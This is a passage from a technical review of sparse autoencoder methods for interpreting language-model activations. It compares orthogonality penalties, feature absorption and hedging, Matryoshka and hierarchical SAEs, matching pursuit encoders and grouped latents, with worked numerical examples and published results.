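| Absorption | 0.220 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.070 |

The absorption result is the most informative because the test compares latents with separately trained classifiers for a known property. The composition score partly measures the overlap that the penalty reduces. It is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain, and nearly orthogonal directions share little that a meta-SAE can use, whatever they represent.

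The same is true of the headline claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features. Korznikov and colleagues counted a direction as distinct if its cosine with every direction in the other SAE was below 0.2. 9% of OrtSAE's directions were distinct, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's. Nearly all random directions would also count as distinct, because in 2,304 dimensions the closest of 65,536 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it.

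Other methods can also reduce absorption without low overlap. At layer 20 of Gemma, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of only 0.015, even though its average nearest-neighbour cosine, 0.148, was higher than OrtSAE's.

Despite these differences, the interpretability scores were about the same at every sparsity level. The scores come from the same kind of yes-or-no test as before, using 50 passages that activate each latent and 50 random ones that don't.

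This test could hardly have detected the improvement in absorption. Suppose a latent's label fits 1% of all passages, but the latent doesn't activate on a quarter of those because more specific latents have absorbed them. A random passage that doesn't activate the latent then has about a 0.25% chance of fitting the label, so a sample of 50 would contain an average of 0.13 passages that fit. Repairing all the absorption would therefore raise the score by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

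Composition is also hard to detect this way, since "red square" is as clear a label as "red". The penalty acts directly only on the decoder directions, and SAEs whose decoder directions were kept close to random scored almost as well as fully trained ones. *AbsTopK* (2025) leaves automated interpretability out of its evaluation because other researchers have questioned the method's reliability.

The equal scores are therefore compatible with a benefit to readers, but they aren't evidence of one. Korznikov and colleagues give some suggestive examples. A BatchTopK latent that was active only on the word "Queen" was close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for that word and one for royal titles. Someone looking at the royal titles latent would presumably see it active on "Queen" as well. Another BatchTopK latent, for "jaw", split into latents for that word, for the mouth, and for the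 token "aw". Splitting features like this uses more of the active latents allowed for each token, which may be why OrtSAE explains slightly less variance.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same combination of results in *C2R*, where they retrained OrtSAE under nearly the same conditions and compared it with their own penalty. Their penalty multiplies the squared cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour by a measure of how active the two are. Each latent's activity is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients across a batch.

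Suppose the parent occurs alone in 90 activations and with the detail in another 10. The L1 sum is 110 with separate latents and 104 with absorption, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. The new measure is √100 + √10 = 13.2 with separate latents and √90 + √20 = 14.0 with absorption, so penalising it favours separate latents. In the experiments, this penalty reduced absorption more than OrtSAE's did, but it didn't significantly change the interpretability score either.

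### Editing one feature at a time

Overlap has a more direct effect on editing. Suppose the later layers of a language model measure each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. Adding δ times direction fⱼ then changes the measurement of every other feature k by δ⟨fₖ, fⱼ⟩. The squares of these side effects add up to

δ² Σ⟨fₖ, fⱼ⟩², with the sum over all features k other than j

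Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, in *Superposition Without Interference?*, turn this into a bound on the model's output. Let v be the mean squared inner product between different directions. Averaged over all m features, the squared difference between the intended output probabilities and the actual ones is at most

½‖A‖² × (B + δ²(m − 1)v)

where ‖A‖ measures how strongly the output can respond to the features, and B is the interference that was present before the edit. Reducing the mean squared overlap therefore lowers the limit on unwanted side effects.

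But no penalty can make this limit small for a large dictionary. The argument behind the Welch bound shows that (m − 1)v is at least m/n − 1 in n dimensions. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, that minimum is 27.4, and random directions already achieve about 28.4. The total is large because it includes 65,535 side effects, though each may be tiny. A penalty can only remove overlap above the minimum. The theorem also assumes that the model uses every inner product unchanged. If later layers ignore small values, as a sparse encoder does, most of the side effects disappear.

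To test the idea, Miller and colleagues started with a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time. They trained it further on mathematics problems with a penalty on the squared inner products between directions, using 1,024 random directions at each step. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, this one counts every pair in the sample, including those pointing in opposite directions. They then fixed the decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13, and retrained parts of the language model and the SAE's encoder.

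The main experiment used 12 latents for men's first names and 30 word problems about a man. Miller and colleagues put each of the 12 names into each problem and swapped its latent for each of the other 11, which gave 3,960 cases. Whenever the original latent became active, they set it to zero and activated the replacement at a strength of 200. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. The original name almost never appeared in either case, so the gain came from inserting the new name, not from removing the old one. The share of correct answers didn't change significantly.

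This is good evidence that a language model can learn to work with features that overlap less, and that names are then easier to insert. It doesn't show that the penalised SAE describes the original model better, because the model changed too. The comparison is fair, since the model without a penalty had the same extra training. But a man's name doesn't affect the arithmetic, so a right answer after a swap is a weak test of whether the edit changed anything else.

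Two other measures of side effects gave less consistent results. The share of the original answer's words that remained in the same order after the edit was 76.3% without a penalty and 77.3% with the strongest one, but 74.6% and 73.0% with two weaker penalties. The other measure, how much the mix of active latents changed, also improved only with the strongest penalty. On problems about animals, the new animal appeared about equally often without the penalty (90.6%) and with it (93.4%), while the penalty raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 72.5%. In a smaller Llama model, stricter penalties made new names appear more often, as in Gemma.

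Penalising overlap has mixed benefits when the language model itself is not retrained. Korznikov and colleagues found no improvement on a test that changes one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, while preserving others. Jin and colleagues' penalty also made little difference on this test. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK at removing misleading cues, such as gender in a classifier that identifies people's professions. At layer 20, it scored 0.322 against 0.308 in Gemma, and 0.151 against 0.103 in Llama. Part of the improvement that Miller and colleagues saw may therefore depend on retraining the model.

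The penalty didn't make the latents easier to read. Given a description of a latent, a language model chose the matching passage from five candidates between 37% and 47% of the time, with no significant difference between penalties. The strongest penalty also reduced the number of latents in use by about a third.

In one example from Miller and colleagues, a latent was active on text about aquariums, and its automatic label mentioned aquarium capacity and fish populations. When they substituted it for the "Mike" latent, the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. The label described the passages that activated the latent, but few people would have predicted from it that the edit would produce a superhero.

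### Near-orthogonality as a test and a design rule

Other researchers use near-orthogonality to judge SAEs, or to decide how many latents should be active. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a vector's coefficients in an orthonormal basis have the same norm as the vector itself. If an SAE's directions are nearly orthogonal, the two norms should be similar. When they differ, the gap gives a lower limit on the dictionary's coherence. Unlike a single figure for the whole dictionary, this check can be made separately for each input.

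However, the theorem only loosely relates the length of the coefficients to the length of the activation. For 12,288 latents in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies a coherence of at least 0.035. Even at 0.035, the theorem guarantees only that the squared length of the coefficients is at least 1/430 of the activation's, and it gives no upper limit. The lengths may be much closer in practice because overlaps partly cancel.

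Lee, Davies and colleagues also use a theorem about random projections to calculate how little overlap a dictionary of a given size could have. Trained decoders often have more overlap than this, which the researchers take as a sign that the decoders are unreliable. But the theorem shows only that a dictionary with less overlap exists, not that the language model uses one. A single pair of very similar latents is also enough to put a decoder above the calculated figure.

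Their design rule adds latents, strongest first, until the norm of the coefficient vector is as close as possible to that of the activation. An extra loss term encourages the two norms to match. The rule removes the need to choose the number of active latents, and at their recommended setting the reconstructions were very accurate. But in layers 6 to 8 of GPT-2, it activated between 2,037 and 2,104 latents at a time, whereas an orthonormal basis would describe the same activations exactly with at most 768 coefficients. In layer 6, a BatchTopK SAE with 1,024 active latents had almost the same error.

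The result also depends on the weight of the extra term. In layer 6, the number of active latents ranged from 315 to 2,344 depending on the weight, so the rule replaces one setting with another. Matching lengths may help detect badly scaled coefficients, but descriptions with 2,000 active latents are far too long for people to read.

### Which inner product should be zero?

All these methods measure overlap with the ordinary inner product, which may not be the right choice for a language model. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, point out that the final activation h affects the output only through its product with a matrix W. If we replace h with Mh, for any invertible matrix M, and adjust W to compensate, every prediction stays the same, but the angles between directions can change. Two directions that are orthogonal in one version of the model may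 therefore overlap in another. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) also treats feature overlap as dependent on the chosen inner product.

Hu and colleagues propose measuring overlap as

⟨u, v⟩_S = uᵀSv, with S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. For the directions a = (1, 0) and u = (0.71, 0.71), this gives an inner product of exactly zero, although they are 45 degrees apart in the ordinary sense. The same is true of any n independent directions in n dimensions. With more directions, some overlap has to remain, because the Welch bound applies whichever inner product is used to define length and angle. Adding b = (0, 1) to the dictionary gives a largest cosine of 0.58 under the new measure, compared with 0.71 under the ordinary one and a lower limit of 0.5.

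In practice, Hu and colleagues estimate S from a large sample of activations, which amounts to whitening them, much as independent component analysis does. They report that activations for unrelated entities are typically not at right angles under the ordinary inner product, but are under their own inner product. If S comes from the same kind of data, though, the average inner product between two independently chosen activations can't exceed 1, while their average squared length is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. Angles near 90 degrees would therefore appear whatever the activations represented, which makes the result less telling than it seems.

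They also score dictionaries on the variance explained and on "stability", a measure of whether overlap is low enough for sparse descriptions to be unique. Existing SAEs explained 48.8% of the variance and had a stability of 68.2%. The SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained scored above 99% on both. However, the stability score uses quantiles of overlap and sparsity, while the recovery theorem depends on the largest overlap, so a high score doesn't guarantee that sparse descriptions are unique.

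The data were also limited to activations for 20,000 named entities. Near-perfect reconstruction required dictionaries that grew with the number of activations, which could also happen if latents were memorising individual inputs. A language model, with manual checks, did judge the new latents more likely to have a single meaning than those of existing SAEs. But the dictionaries differed in their training data as well as their geometry, so the improvement can't be credited to the inner product. Hu and colleagues also distinguish the uniqueness of a description, which can be proved mathematically, from whether each part of it has one meaning, which only experiments can show.

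### Features that really do overlap

A more basic objection is that some features should overlap. Suppose a model represents "cat" and "dog" as directions with a cosine of 0.5, because both are pets. If an SAE has only two latents for them and these must be orthogonal, the best fit turns each direction outwards by 15 degrees. A text about cats then has coefficients of 0.97 for the cat latent and 0.26 for the dog latent, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the text is slightly about dogs.

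With a third latent, the penalty could instead help. The SAE could represent "cat" as 0.71 times a "pet" direction plus 0.71 times a cat-specific direction, and "dog" as the same combination with a dog-specific direction. All three directions would be orthogonal, and the reader would see what cats and dogs share, as with "Queen" and the royal titles. But not every overlap comes from a shared part. If the days of the week lie around a circle in a plane, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. Two orthogonal latents could describe every position on the circle, but neither would represent a particular day.

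*Spectral Superposition* (2026) treats such arrangements as meaningful and argues that describing features as independent directions loses information. Overlap can also help the network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how features that tend to occur together can share directions so that their interference strengthens the signal instead of adding noise.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both latents are active. They define the effective interference between latents i and j as the product of three quantities:

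- the inner product of their directions
- the share of activations in which both are active
- the average product of their coefficients when both are active

If the latents for two days of the week have a cosine of 0.62 but are never active together, they have no effective interference. Effective interference is 0.01 for two latents with a cosine of 0.05 that are both active at strength 1 in a fifth of activations.

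Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that overlap across the dictionary rose during training while effective interference fell from an early peak. Training therefore tended to separate the directions that were used together, even without a penalty. *From Flat to Hierarchical* builds a related idea into the encoder, which favours orthogonality between successive latents but allows overlap among alternatives. In Costa and Tolooshams's standard SAEs, the absolute values of the remaining interactions still added up to 40–50% of the energy in the reconstruction, and most of these interactions were positive.

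Effective interference can't replace the penalty, though, because it can't detect absorption. The "starts with S" latent and the "short" latent overlap heavily but are never active together, so their effective interference is zero. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge this limitation of their measure and note that low interference doesn't make a latent meaningful. Overlapping latents that are never active together may be true alternatives, like Monday and Tuesday, or a parent and the child that absorbed it. Distinguishing these two cases requires outside evidence, such as a classifier for the parent feature.

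The fall in absorption shows that OrtSAE's penalty removes some false overlap, but how much true overlap it removes is unknown. Explained variance fell by less than 0.01 in the tests at layer 20, which suggests limited damage, but rare features contribute little to that figure. Jin and colleagues worry that a uniform penalty could push a rare latent away from a valid direction before it has settled. Their own penalty is weaker for less active latents, although they concede that it too may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions. When they applied it to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell further but reconstruction became significantly worse.

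Another option is to leave the overlap in place and control how the encoder responds to it. For a = (1, 0) and u = (0.71, 0.71), an encoder can compute the coefficient of a as the first coordinate minus the second, and that of u as 1.41 times the second. For a + u, or (1.71, 0.71), this gives 1 and 1, so both coefficients are right despite the 45-degree angle. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a penalty that pushes each latent's encoder weights to be orthogonal to the other latents' decoder directions. Costa and Tolooshams found that ordinary training has a similar effect on latents that are often strongly active together. One encoder can't do this perfectly for every combination of latents, because the right weights for one latent depend on which others are active.

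A good encoder can therefore partly make up for overlap when we read features from an activation. When we edit the activation, the outcome depends on how the language model's later layers use it. If they use the same weights as this encoder, adding a to the activation doesn't change the value they compute for u. If they take the inner product with u instead, adding a raises that value by 0.71, however accurately the SAE described the activation before the edit.

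## Does arranging features in a hierarchy make them easier to read?

A hierarchy can keep a general latent active when a more specific one is active too, so the general latent's inactivity is better evidence that its feature is absent. This works best when the specific latent adds a detail to the general one. A treelet merge instead replaces the two latents with a weighted sum and a difference, neither of which matches a feature. Researchers have shown that several kinds of hierarchical sparse autoencoder (SAE) reduce absorption, where a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one is active. However, the evidence that people find the latents easier to read consists mostly of examples.

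### A treelet merge of two latents

An invented example shows what treelets would do to an SAE's latents. Suppose one latent represents dogs and is active at strength 1 on 20% of tokens. Another represents being a corgi and is active at strength 1 on 5% of tokens, always together with the first. Their variances are 0.16 and 0.0475 and their covariance is 0.04, which gives a correlation of 0.46. If no other pair has a higher correlation, the treelet algorithm merges these two first. The rotation angle satisfies tan 2θ = 0.08/0.1125, so it is 17.7 degrees, and the new coordinates are

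sum = 0.95 × parent + 0.30 × child

difference = 0.95 × child − 0.30 × parent

Here is how they compare with the original latents, and with what an SAE would produce if the corgi latent absorbed the dog direction:

| Token | Share of tokens | Parent, child | With absorption | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another breed of dog | 15% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.95, −0.30 |
| Corgi | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1.26, 0.65 |
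| Anything else | 80% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The sum is active on every dog, so it doesn't have the gap that absorption leaves, but it is strongest on corgis. Someone who labelled it from its top passages would see only corgis, although three quarters of the tokens that activate it are about other dogs.

The difference is harder to read because it contrasts corgis with other dogs instead of indicating whether a corgi is present. For a dog that isn't a corgi, it is −0.30. The sign still identifies corgis in this example, but only because every feature has the same strength. If a text activates the parent at strength 3 and the child at 0.9, the difference is about −0.05, and a reader relying on the sign would wrongly conclude that there is no corgi.

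The merge loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original latents, but it makes the descriptions longer. The average number of non-zero coefficients per token rises from 0.25 to 0.40, because every dog token now needs two.

### A parent at right angles to the detail

In the example, we assumed that the SAE had already found a dog direction and a separate direction for the corgi detail. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that language models represent hierarchies in this way. They tested the idea on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links English words to more general ones.

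Park and colleagues' argument starts from how a language model chooses the next token. The model scores each token by the inner product of a vector for the context with a vector for that token. Adding a vector v to the context vector therefore changes each token's score by the inner product of that token's vector with v. If v represents "animal" and nothing else, it should raise the scores of all animal words equally. The vectors for mammal words and bird words then have the same inner product with v, so the difference between any two of them is orthogonal to v. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for a parent and its child: the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal".

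The two concepts can still overlap heavily. If "animal" is (1, 0) and "mammal" is (1, 0.5), their cosine similarity is 0.89, but the added detail (0, 0.5) is orthogonal to "animal". The inner product with the "animal" direction is 1 for both vectors, so the detail doesn't change the reading of the parent. The treelet sum, by contrast, rises from 0.95 to 1.26 when the detail is present.

The right angles hold after whitening, which makes them weaker evidence. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the same orthogonality appears even without a hierarchy. Suppose four unrelated words have orthonormal vectors. In terms of those vectors, the average of all four (the "parent") is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and the average of the first two is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Subtracting the parent from the average of the first two gives the "detail", (0.25, 0.25, −0.25,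 −0.25), which is orthogonal to the parent. The same is true of any set of orthonormal vectors and any subset of it, so orthogonality between a parent and a detail doesn't show that the model treats the words as a hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but explain it more simply. They observed that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often, and proved that this alone is enough to produce a hierarchical pattern in word vectors. In their example, organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. The first principal component is roughly constant across the hierarchy. The second has opposite signs for plants and animals, and the next two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. They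 found this order in word vectors from word2vec, an older method, and in Gemma 2B's vectors for output tokens.

These components resemble treelet differences, although Nava and Wyart compare them to Haar wavelets and don't discuss treelets. At the lowest level, for instance, one of their building blocks is

(flower + tree − bird − fish)/2

This contrast is easy to label because both sides have names. "Corgis as opposed to all other dogs" is much less natural. In the theory, splits at the same level also explain equal variance, so PCA can mix them. For example, one component might separate flowers and birds from trees and fish.

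Most SAEs also describe activations in earlier layers, whereas *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues studied the vectors for output tokens, and that their method can't handle names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth". Their idea has still influenced dictionary design. For example, *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds a tree of visual concepts in which each child differs from its parent by an orthogonal vector.

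### Nested dictionaries and feature hedging

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that each include the previous one, up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the total error across these reconstructions, which pushes the first latents towards general features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five levels, the smallest of which had 2,048 latents.

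Nesting makes absorption increase the reconstruction error. Suppose the first level contains only a latent for the parent direction p, the second level adds one more latent, and a token's activation is p + c. If the parent latent is active, the first level fails to reconstruct only c, and its squared error is 1. If the second latent has absorbed the parent, the first level reconstructs nothing, and its error is 2. With an L1 penalty of weight λ at each level, and ignoring the shrinkage it causes, absorption lowers the total loss only when λ is above 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ.

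In Gemma, with 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter test, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It used one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE spread the same information over three. It was also better for removing one concept without affecting others. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

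Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had one that covered female words in general.

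Automated interpretability scores for 1,000 latents were about the same as for BatchTopK. As with OrtSAE, the test could hardly have detected the drop in absorption. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss what matters to people, and suggest human studies as future work.

Nesting also introduces its own error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for its features mixes correlated features. The paper calls this hedging, because the SAE gets a lower reconstruction error by representing two features imperfectly than by representing one perfectly. The first levels of a Matryoshka SAE are especially prone to hedging because they are small SAEs.

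The dog and corgi example shows why. If the first level has one latent and it points exactly in the dog direction, the average squared error is 0.050, all of it from corgis. Tilting the latent to 0.96 dog + 0.29 corgi lowers the error to 0.035. These weights nearly match those of the treelet sum, because both methods find the single direction that captures as much of the two features as possible. In one of Chanin and colleagues' experiments, the parent was active 25% of the time and the child 5%, and the child's weight in the learned latent was about a quarter of the parent's, the same ratio a treelet merge of those two features would give. Treelets mix features by design, but this mixing is a defect in an SAE that is supposed to separate them.

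The treelet can correct for the mixing because its difference is negative when the parent occurs alone. An SAE's latents usually can't be negative, so part of the corgi direction tends to remain in the reconstruction of every other dog. Increasing the L1 penalty doesn't help, because adding some of the child to the parent latent doesn't make that latent active more often. Hedging can also have the opposite effect. When two features were negatively correlated, the latent learned one of them minus a little of the other.

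To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the new features, they should lose those parts. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which links style sheets and other files to a page. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still occurred with 65,536. Making a dictionary smaller therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

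Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two can partly cancel out. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller levels of a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. With one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level produced a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, they got the best results on several tests by giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, though higher weights worked better on one test of removing unwanted cues. A single set of weights can't balance every parent and child, because the right balance depends on how often the two occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs, and tries to reduce the remaining redundancy.

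### A small autoencoder under each latent

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general one, so a reader has to work out the tree. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the tree into the SAE. Each top-level latent has its own small SAE, with 16 or 64 sublatents. For each activation, the computation works as follows:

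1. The top level selects its 32 strongest latents.
2. Each selected latent projects the activation onto its own small subspace, which has four or eight dimensions.
3. Within that subspace, at most one sublatent becomes active.
4. The reconstruction adds up the directions of the selected latents and the details supplied by their sublatents.

This hierarchy follows Park and colleagues' account, in which "corgi" is "dog" plus a detail that is meaningful only for dogs. A sublatent can be active only when its parent is, so it can't fire in place of its parent. Another top-level latent still can, and absorption on the first-letter test was lower than in standard SAEs but didn't disappear.

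Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. The reconstructions were considerably better than those of standard SAEs with the same number of top-level latents, and the extra computation was small. However, 32 sublatents can be active alongside the 32 active latents, so a description can contain twice as many coefficients as in the standard SAE. This probably accounts for part of the improvement.

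The hierarchical SAE also duplicated fewer latents across languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, compared with 3.1 in a standard SAE. French and Spanish shared 5.1, compared with 4.4. A reader would therefore have to learn slightly fewer labels that differ only in language.

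Evidence that the hierarchy itself is readable comes from examples. One top-level latent responds to question words and has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who". Another responds to airports and has sublatents for American airports and airport size. The researchers published hundreds of such examples but avoided general automated interpretability scores because other work had found them misleading, particularly for abstract features.

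The examples also show that a sublatent covers something more specific within its parent's topic, but isn't necessarily a subtype of it. The tree therefore isn't a taxonomy. A latent for marriage has a sublatent for divorce, which isn't a kind of marriage, and a latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which isn't a kind of region.

The limit of one active sublatent per top-level latent suits details that exclude each other, such as breeds of dog, but not details that can occur together, such as a dog's size and color. For a small brown dog, the SAE would have to represent both details with a single sublatent, drop one, or use another top-level latent.

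### Matching pursuit as an encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* bases the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) on conditional orthogonality, in which features at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, while those at the same level may overlap. For example, "dog" would be orthogonal to the detail that distinguishes corgis, but the details for corgis and terriers could be similar. The MP-SAE doesn't store a tree of these features.

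The encoder uses matching pursuit to choose one direction at a time. After each step, the unexplained remainder is orthogonal to the direction just chosen, so the next choice tends to describe something new. The remainder is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the most recent direction, although Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly orthogonal to the earlier ones too.

The test of this design used artificial data with 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features were at the top level, and three of these had three children each. When none of the features overlapped, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both absorbed parents into their children. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this in some runs, but gave siblings directions that partly opposed each other. MP-SAE recovered every feature, and did so again when features at the same level had a cosine similarity of 0.3. It recovered them partly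 at 0.6. At 0.9, all the SAEs did badly.

This test is easier than it first appears. The dictionary wasn't overcomplete, since there were as many dimensions as features. The other SAEs also had to meet a target of 1.36 active latents on average, while MP-SAE continued until its remaining error was small or its set of latents stopped changing. MP-SAE therefore gained less from merging a parent and child into one latent. If such a merged latent existed, matching pursuit would select it. The activation p + c has inner products of 1, 1 and 1.41 with the directions p, c and (p + c)/√2, so the encoder selects the mixture and stops.

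The test also left out the classic case in which matching pursuit fails. On TwinSine, matching pursuit chose a frequency between two close ones because both were present at once. In Costa and colleagues' data, only one top-level feature was active at a time, with at most one of its children. Features that were active together were always orthogonal, so matching pursuit with the true dictionary would have made no mistakes, however similar the siblings were. MP-SAE's poor results at 0.9 must therefore come from learning the wrong dictionary.

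In a language model, similar features may well occur together, as in a sentence about both cats and dogs. Suppose their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and both are active at strength 1. The activation's inner product with each direction is then 1.5. If the encoder picks "cat" first, it gives "cat" a coefficient of 1.5, which leaves only 0.75 for "dog". A reader would think the text was twice as much about cats as about dogs. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, the coefficients would be 1.9 and 0.19. Orthogonal matching pursuit would refit both coefficients to 1, provided it had chosen the right directions. If the dictionary also contained a direction halfway between the two, either method would choose that direction instead of "cat" and "dog".

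Training could reduce this danger by learning a dictionary in which features that occur together overlap less. The low overlap between MP-SAE's active latents doesn't show that this happens, because the encoder tends to choose latents that overlap little even when they are the wrong ones. For example, when it chooses the halfway direction, only one latent is active, so there is no overlap. A better test would use artificial data in which similar siblings often occur together.

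Each further step of MP-SAE lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged, so a person can read the first few latents and continue only if the description seems too coarse. The order doesn't necessarily run from general to specific, though. If the activation is 0.5p + 2c, where p is the general feature and c is the specific one, the encoder selects c first.

Most of the evidence comes from models that process images. In models that handle both images and captions, standard SAEs tended to learn latents that responded to only one of the two, while MP-SAE learned more that responded to both. A single latent for zebras in photographs and in text would be easier to interpret than two. For their language experiments, Costa and colleagues used a small model trained on children's stories. They measured reconstruction and overlap, but not how well people or language models could label the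 latents. They present MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical features, not as a generally better SAE, and warn that it may not suit features without this structure.

### Grouping latents from the bottom up

Another approach is to train an ordinary SAE first and then group its latents, much as treelets group variables. Bussmann and colleagues built an interactive tree of this kind for the children's story model, linking related latents across SAEs of 30 to 10,000 latents. Huang and Hahn's tests of clustered SAE latents give some evidence that such groups can be useful.

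The hierarchy depends on how similarity is measured, and absorption can distort the obvious measures. The correct dog and corgi latents have a correlation of 0.46. If the corgi latent absorbs the dog direction, the two are never active together, and their correlation falls to −0.10. A treelet or any other method that groups latents by co-activation would then separate the parent from its child. Clustering by direction would keep them together, because their directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but it would also group true alternatives such as Monday and Tuesday. A tree built after training can therefore reproduce the errors it was meant to reveal.

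In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) form the groups during training instead. Their SAE, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of several directions. It selects the groups whose coefficient vectors are longest, and all the coefficients in a selected group can be non-zero. Sparsity applies to the number of selected groups, so training does not reward dividing one feature among several latents within a group.

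Some features may need more than one direction. For example, months of the year lie around a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B. An SAE that can use only one latent at a time needs 16 directions to describe every point on a circle to within 10% of the radius, even if coefficients can be negative. Halving the allowed error roughly doubles that number. If two latents can be active together, two orthogonal directions are enough to describe every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for features of any dimension, and show that an L1 penalty rewards extra directions even when the SAE already has a complete set.

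They compared SASA with other SAEs on GPT-2 Small. Each had 24,576 directions and about 120 active coefficients per token, which in SASA meant 20 active groups of six:

| | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, families such as months and colours | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability score | 87.7% | 83.2% |
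| Language-model performance preserved | 99.7% | 98.7% |

A Matryoshka SAE had a family absorption rate of 46.4% and the highest interpretability score, 88.4%. The family absorption test favours SASA somewhat because it compares a whole SASA group with single latents. The third row is a fairer comparison because every method had the same number of coefficients. For each family, a classifier could use one SASA group or up to six latents from another SAE to identify which month or colour was present.

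SASA's groups also affect the language model's output. In contexts where a month was expected, removing the part of an activation that lay in the month group lowered Mistral-7B's probability of producing one from 86% to 41%. In other contexts, adding a vector from that group raised the probability from 6% to 79%, while control vectors had little effect.

The lower interpretability score reflects a real difficulty for the reader. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, so its label has to be as broad as "words for time". A reader can tell from this label when the group is active, but not which word is present. That information is in the group's six coefficients, and the individual directions have no special meaning, as with the subspaces that DAS finds. A reader needs a plot of the group, or a classifier trained on it, to find out more. On the other hand, there are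 4,096 groups to label instead of 24,576 latents.

### When the tree is wrong

A tree gives each feature one parent, but many concepts have several. Even WordNet isn't a tree, so Nava and Wyart had to choose a single parent for each word to make it one. They also left out words that had more than one of the meanings they studied. A tomato can be a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. If an SAE places it under fruit, a reader who looks under vegetables won't find it.

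The harm from a wrong merge depends on the method. Suppose the latents for Paris and fashion are correlated in the training text and equally common, so a treelet merges them with a 45-degree rotation. If a text about the Paris sewers has a Paris latent of 1 and a fashion latent of 0, the sum and difference both have magnitude 0.71. The reader has to combine them to see that fashion isn't involved, which the original latents showed directly. But reversing the rotation recovers the original latents exactly.

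In a hierarchical SAE, a sublatent stays at zero whenever its parent isn't selected. If the sublatent for divorce belongs to a latent for marriage, it will miss a phrase like "divorced from reality" unless the marriage latent is also selected. If a child feature occurs without its supposed parent 10% of the time, its sublatent misses those cases. Someone looking for every instance of a feature would be safer with a latent that has no parent.

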